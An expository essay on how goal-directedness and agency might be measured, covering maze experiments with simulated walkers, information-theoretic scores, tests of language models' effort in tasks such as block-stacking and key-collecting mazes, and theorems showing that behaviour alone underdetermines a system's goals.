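Orseau and colleagues tried this on a yellow triangle in a simulated maze with four balloons of different colours. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in the square ahead, which may be a wall, one of the balloons, or nothing. That makes 24 possible situations. A rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. If the triangle is an agent, it wants one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route to it.

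The table gives the number of bits needed to describe each path, converted from the units Orseau and colleagues used. An explanation that needs fewer bits is better, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favor.

| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 | Device |
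| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Probably a device |

The odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle going straight to the magenta balloon is an agent. The triangle that takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon wastes nearly half of them, but the odds that it is an agent are higher, at almost 100,000 to 1. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a walker would be unlikely to get there without trying.

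The triangle that turns at walls has one simple reaction, which accounts for everything it does. Orseau and colleagues think that once we notice this, it no longer seems to want to avoid the walls. We reached the same conclusion about the early Roomba.

The triangle that switches balloons counts as an agent only because the test allows agents to change goals. Explaining its path with a single fixed goal would take 133 bits, far more than the device explanation needs. Allowing changes is reasonable, since people also change their minds on the way to places, but each change has to carry a penalty. Otherwise, we could explain any path by saying that the triangle kept changing its mind. In the version that Orseau and colleagues used, a switch becomes less probable the longer the walk has lasted.

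The random walk shows a weakness of the method. A plain list of the 100 moves, at two bits each, takes 200 bits, which is shorter than either explanation. The calculation still gives a probability of 92 per cent that the triangle is a device, because the method allows only those two explanations.

Even in the cases where the agent wins, the goal may have been the experimenter's and not the triangle's, as with Peacocke's puppet, because the experimenter could make the triangle follow any path.

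### Sixteen to one, and 440 to one

A smaller example with invented numbers shows why detours matter. Suppose a walker on a board of 64 squares can move one square at a time north, south, east or west.

First the walker goes straight east and stops at the edge. The device description, "keep going east", takes 2 bits because it picks out one of four directions, while the goal description, "reach that square", takes 6 because it picks out one of 64 squares. If both fit the path equally well, the device description is favored by 2⁶ ÷ 2², or 16 to 1.

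Next the walker takes an eight-step detour round some obstacles. No single direction fits, so the device explanation has to list all eight moves at 2 bits each, or 16 bits in total. The goal still takes 6 bits. If the agent explanation gives each step a probability of 0.9, it gives the whole path a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The odds in favour of the agent explanation are then 2¹⁶ ÷ 2⁶ × 0.43, or about 440 to 1.

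If we put the walker down in two more places and it takes an eight-step detour to the same square each time, the device explanation needs 48 bits for its three lists. The goal explanation still needs only 6, because we state the goal just once. The odds rise to about 350 billion to 1.

A falling stone is like the walker that goes east. We can say that it wants to reach the ground, but "keep going down" is a shorter description. Orseau and colleagues similarly point out that wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do.

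A robot vacuum that finds its dock from three different rooms is like the walker that takes detours, and so, apparently, is a stream that winds down a valley. If we compare "reach the sea" only with a list of the stream's turns, the calculation classifies the stream as an agent. To avoid this, we have to include the rule "go to the lowest neighbouring square" among the device explanations. The rule fits the stream's path perfectly, and if it is one of 16 simple rules, it takes 4 bits to specify, so the device explanation is favoured by about 9 to 1. The calculation can therefore give the right answer about a river only if somebody has already thought of the right physical explanation.

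### A thermostat on the knife edge

Orseau and colleagues also discuss two of Dennett's examples without calculating anything. They place the thermostat on the borderline. We can describe it as a device that starts heating if the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that makes sure the temperature stays close to the setting. These descriptions are about equally simple, so if they also fit the thermostat's behavior equally well, the odds between them stay about even however long we watch.

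Their other example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. Its policy network suggests a move for any position without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent only requires saying that it "wants to win at the game of go". They think there is strong reason to take the intentional stance towards it, even though it only reacts. Block would object that, by the same reasoning, his table of recorded conversations has a goal, and he would be right, because the calculation depends only on behaviour.

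Like "it is trying to achieve checkmate", the short description of AlphaGo leaves us to work out what a good move would be. If we measure an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, we can write a program that works out the moves and call it a device. Every agent then has a device description that is at most a fixed amount longer than its agent description, so the test can't favour the agent description by more than a fixed factor.

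Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a program takes to run. But if we count a device's calculations and not an agent's planning, agents have an unfair advantage, and almost anything may look like an agent. They propose to correct this with an extra penalty on goals, such as counting the length of each goal twice. That may be sensible, but somebody has to decide how to weigh the length of a description against its running time. Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective and accept that it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

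### A score for the mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* drops the comparison with devices and measures how much better we can predict a thing's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of one half and scores an average of ln 0.5, or −0.69. Someone who assumes the mouse wants cheese but makes a mistake one time in five scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The difference, 0.19, measures how goal-directed the mouse is towards cheese. On this measure, a mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because we could predict it just as well.

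The lectern scores zero on this measure, as does anything that can't affect the outcome or can do only one thing. Scores are also low for easy goals. In one experiment, a simulated walker had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew it off course. As the researchers made the goal region larger, the best possible walker's score fell, because more routes would have ended there anyway.

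One theorem bears on whose goal a clean floor is. If a system's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the outcome. As long as the brush works, a robot vacuum's movements affect how clean the floor is only through which squares it covers, so it must score at least as high for covering the floor as for cleaning it.

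However, beating random guesses is a low standard. If we treat the direction in which a marble rolls as its choice, the marble always "chooses" the bottom of the bowl and gets the highest possible score. To use the measure, we have to decide what counts as a choice and which outcomes to consider. If we count a thing's own movements as outcomes, anything that behaves predictably gets the highest score, because we can say its goal is to make exactly those movements. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that we would therefore learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

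In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask instead how the behaviour might have arisen. They compare picking a complete set of responses at random with picking a random goal and then a set of responses that achieves it nearly as well as possible. A thing is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce its behaviour. In a stricter version, the goal assigns rewards to only a few situations, so achieving it usually takes planning.

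The first comparison used small simulated worlds with ten places and four possible actions. A simple statistical classifier could often tell the two kinds of behaviour apart, mainly by whether the behaviour led to staying in one place for good. Goal-directed behaviour did so less often and tended to lead to places with more ways out.

Xu and Rivera also tried an approximation on LLaMA-2-7B, an early language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every word of the answers to mathematics problems and others on only one word per answer, which they treated as equivalent to a rare reward. A classifier could identify which training a copy had received from its internal activity, even when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. This is good evidence that the training leaves a trace, but weaker evidence that the trace is a goal, because a model could learn from one word per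 answer without becoming any more inclined to pursue anything.

### Blocks and a useless key

A thing can fail to reach its goal because it lacks the ability or because it isn't really trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

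In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contains some error. Everitt and colleagues first find out how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task. From this they calculate how tall its towers should be. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the model is capable of 17, and it manages 16.5. Its score is the 1.5 centimetres it gained over random towers divided by the 2 it could have gained, or 0.75.

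They tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Often the models measured the blocks too few times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Encouraging the models to try harder helped only a little. All eight are now old, so these scores are not a guide to what current models do.

The score measures how hard a system works toward a goal we assign to it, not whether it has a goal. A working thermostat keeps the room as close to the set temperature as it can, so it would presumably score close to 1.

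*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a maze, but its walker makes its own moves. GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, saw a text version of the whole maze and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. But it did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected the maze, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that it was responding to the maze's layout rather than to some accidental feature of the text.

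In one maze, the model needed a key to open a door on its way, and it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Then the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key about two thirds of the time.

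We could say that the model wanted to reach the goal square and was sometimes distracted, that it also had a weaker wish to collect keys, or that it wrongly believed the key might be useful. All three explanations fit the numbers. To distinguish the last two, we could tell the model plainly that the key opens nothing and see whether it goes for the key less often.

Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity. It showed approximately where the model "thought" it and the goal were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. As with the vacuum that swerves round a missing chair, such a map can help us tell a mistake about the surroundings from a lack of interest in the goal.

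### One machine with two goals

The three accounts of the key raise a problem for every test in this section. Even if one goal explains a thing's behaviour very well, another may explain it just as well.

Consider a machine with a lamp and two levers. If the lamp is on, it pushes the left lever, and if the lamp is off, it pushes the right one. Then it stops. Here are two accounts of why:

| | First account | Second account |
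|---|---|---|
| What it wants | To get a drop of juice | To avoid a drop of juice |
| What it believes when the lamp is on | The left lever gives juice | The right lever gives juice |
| What it believes when the lamp is off | The right lever gives juice | The left lever gives juice |
| What it should therefore do | Left if on, right if off | Left if on, right if off |

The two goals are opposites, but they lead to exactly the same behaviour because the beliefs are opposites too. We can't tell which goal the machine has by checking which lever really gives juice, since the machine may be wrong. If it could learn, we could swap the levers and see whether it behaved differently. But it can't, so we can't find out anything more by watching it.

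We might do better by looking at the machine's internal states. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set out the conditions for reading those states as beliefs. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see everything that matters.) We must assign each state a set of probabilities about the world. Whenever an input moves the machine into a new state, that state's probabilities must be the ones Bayes' rule would give. And the machine's outputs must be the best possible for some goal, given those beliefs.

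This is demanding, and Biehl and Virgo show that at least one machine satisfies it. The machine stores a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as its confidence that the hidden part of its world is in one condition rather than another. It does one thing if the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. But the definition requires only consistency. The machine's beliefs don't have to be true, and neither the hidden condition nor the reward has to exist outside the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo therefore use "agent" for the machine together with an interpretation, not for the machine alone.

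*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that behaviour alone can settle little about a system's goals. An observer who knows what a system would do in response to every possible series of inputs can always find at least one combination of a goal and a believed environment for which that behaviour is the best possible. For example, if the system believes it will fail whatever it does, every action is equally good.

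That interpretation is useless, because it would fit any other behaviour too. So McGregor and colleagues ask when a goal and a set of beliefs would make a system's actual behaviour the only best one. They find that this is possible for every system that always responds in the same way to the same history, and for no others. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), contains the proof. If a system behaves predictably, we can suppose it believes that it will lose all hope of success as soon as it does anything else. If it behaves randomly, it is mixing several predictable behaviours, and each of these would have done at least as well. (There are exceptions when the system has limits such as a lack of memory.)

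The theorem implies that we can treat even a stone as having a goal and beliefs that give it an excellent reason to lie still. The lectern raised the same problem, but now there is a proof that we can always tailor a belief to fit. McGregor and colleagues call the result a no-go theorem "in a sense", and they mean it as a challenge to tests like the one with the yellow triangle. If every predictable behaviour fits some goal, we can't recognise agents merely by finding a goal that fits.

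They also give an example in which a sensible agent seems to have the wrong beliefs. The agent wants to succeed at least once, but it can't tell when it has. On its first move, it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and entering room X. Otherwise, it fails and enters room Y, which looks the same. In X it could succeed again by doing A, but in Y it must do B to succeed. It should do B, even though it is probably in X, because in X it already has what it wanted. An observer could say it is convinced it is in Y, or that it thinks it is probably in X and has nothing left to gain there.

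### Breaking a code

McCarthy was much less worried about rival interpretations. He compared finding a system's beliefs and goals to breaking a code, where a short message may have several solutions but a long one rarely has more than one.

A simple code that replaces each letter with another has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so it takes 88 bits to specify one. Because English is very repetitive, each letter of a message provides about 3.2 bits for ruling out wrong keys. After 88 ÷ 3.2, or roughly 28 letters, usually only one key still produces readable English.

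McGregor's observer has the longest message possible, a complete account of everything the system would ever do, and still can't find a unique solution. This doesn't refute McCarthy, whose comparison depends on the key being much shorter than the message. When the key is as long as the message, as in a one-time pad, we can decode the message into any text of the same length by choosing a suitable key, so we can't work out the original text from the message alone. The belief that one must do exactly what one does is a key of this sort, because to state it we have to write out the whole behaviour. If we insist on short goals and beliefs, as Orseau and colleagues do, we rule out most of these artificial interpretations.

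McGregor and colleagues more or less agree. They doubt that such a belief would ever usefully explain anything, and they think their work has a crucial gap because it provides no way to tell which interpretations are better.

But the machine with the two levers is still a problem for McCarthy, because "it wants juice" and "it wants to avoid juice" are equally short descriptions. In a more complex creature, the reversed account would have to include many false beliefs. If we say that a dog wants to avoid its dinner, we have to add that every evening it is wrong about where the dinner is, and that it never learns. Dennett's rule that a thing's beliefs should mostly be true excludes this account, and so do McCarthy's standards for a good assignment of beliefs. Its length doesn't exclude it, so we need those rules as well.

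### Cheese, mozzarella and olives

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that we can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse that goes after cheese might want that particular piece or any cheese, might want it now or just some time today, and might or might not still come if we offered cheese only with olives.

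We can answer some of these questions by experiment, as with the plankton and the lamps. If we replace the cheddar with mozzarella and the mouse comes just as fast, it wasn't after cheddar in particular. Each experiment rules out some descriptions, though never all of them. The mouse may not distinguish between the remaining ones, but it can still have a goal, just as a customer who doesn't care about the brand can still want a beer.

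Their examples are a bigger problem for particular measures. Suppose a mouse is searching a maze that contains no cheese. Nothing it does can get it cheese, so *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives it a score of zero, the same as a mouse wandering about, even though it may be looking for cheese as hard as it can. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* does warn that a low score shows only a lack of evidence, and the remedy here is to test the mouse in a maze with cheese.

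Adding a second mouse makes the calculation harder. If each mouse can see what the other does, the first may walk away from the cheese as a bluff. To tell a bluff from a poor sense of smell, the second mouse has to work out what the first expects it to think. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't make the goals less real, since people who bluff at poker still have goals.

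They also tried to find goals inside very simple neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. Then they trained another program to identify which task a network had learned from its raw settings, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can do the same job with very different settings. The result supports only the weaker claim that this method couldn't detect this difference from the settings. Arghal and colleagues did recover a rough map and a goal location from a model's activity while it was working. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal at all.

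Rajcic and Søgaard think the measures have some use, but they hold that a score describes the fit between a system and the model somebody has chosen for it, not a property of the system alone. They would rather put AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents and watch what develops.

### A person with a stick

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument of this kind. They start from a definition of agency much like the one that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, which they divide into four conditions, and argue that we can't apply any of them without first making a choice:

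- **A boundary.** We have to decide what belongs to the agent. If a person is feeling the way with a stick, the stick could be part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- **A source of action.** Whether a thing causes its own actions depends on which variables we include in our account of the causes.
- **A goal.** We can always find some goal that fits, so we need a principle for deciding which ones are meaningful. A rock might have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock.
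- **Adaptation.** A machine with a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs. We can call that adapting, or we can say that it has never changed.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that a thing is an agent only relative to a frame. They argue for this philosophically rather than proving it, and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

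They are right that we have to make these choices, as we did with the thermostat's boiler and the vacuum's map. But some of these choices only settle what we are asking about. If one person asks whether the thermostat keeps the room warm by itself and another asks about the whole heating system, they can give different answers without disagreeing.

Some frames are still better than others. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We could describe this as its goal, and a working thermostat set to 20 would then have the same goal. But if we open a window, only the working one runs the boiler for longer. A frame that can't represent this difference is a poor one for studying thermostats. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames, but suggest that we might choose the one that predicts or explains the most, which would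 bring us back to Dennett's test of predictive usefulness.

### Memory, drift and a thermostat in two classes

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that on this view agency would belong to the observer's perspective and not to the thing. They also think that behaviour is a poor guide, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. So they propose to look at how a system processes information, and they sort systems into three classes:

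- **Class I** systems simply react. They may strengthen or weaken a signal, but they have no memory.
- **Class II** systems have a memory, so their response depends on past inputs as well as the present one. The rule that combines them never changes.
- **Class III** systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done.

Being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient. This condition would exclude AlphaGo's policy network after training, because the network's rule no longer changes. Orseau and colleagues, however, thought the same network strongly invited the intentional stance.

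Kagan and colleagues illustrate each class with a simulated device. For Class II, they use a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. For Class III, they add a mechanism that slowly adjusts the memristor's sensitivity according to its recent activity. They feed a regular wave into each device and plot its output against its input. The Class I device traces fixed lines. The memristor traces a loop because the same input gives different outputs depending on what came before. It repeats the same loop every time. The Class III device also traces a loop, but that loop gradually drifts.

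Their example of Class I is an odd thermostat that switches on and off on a regular timer, regardless of its input, so it doesn't regulate anything. They also list a type of on-off thermostat under Class II. A thermostat with a two-degree band clearly belongs there, because its behavior depends on which limit it last reached, which is a simple form of memory and would produce a loop in their plot.

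Their method doesn't avoid behaviour either, since they identify a device's class by its output when they put in a known signal. Looking at the equations instead leads to the choice that Abel and colleagues described. In the Class III device, two slowly changing quantities set the sensitivity and the baseline. If we count them as part of the rule, the rule changes. If we count them as part of the memory, the equations that govern them never change, and the device is in Class II.
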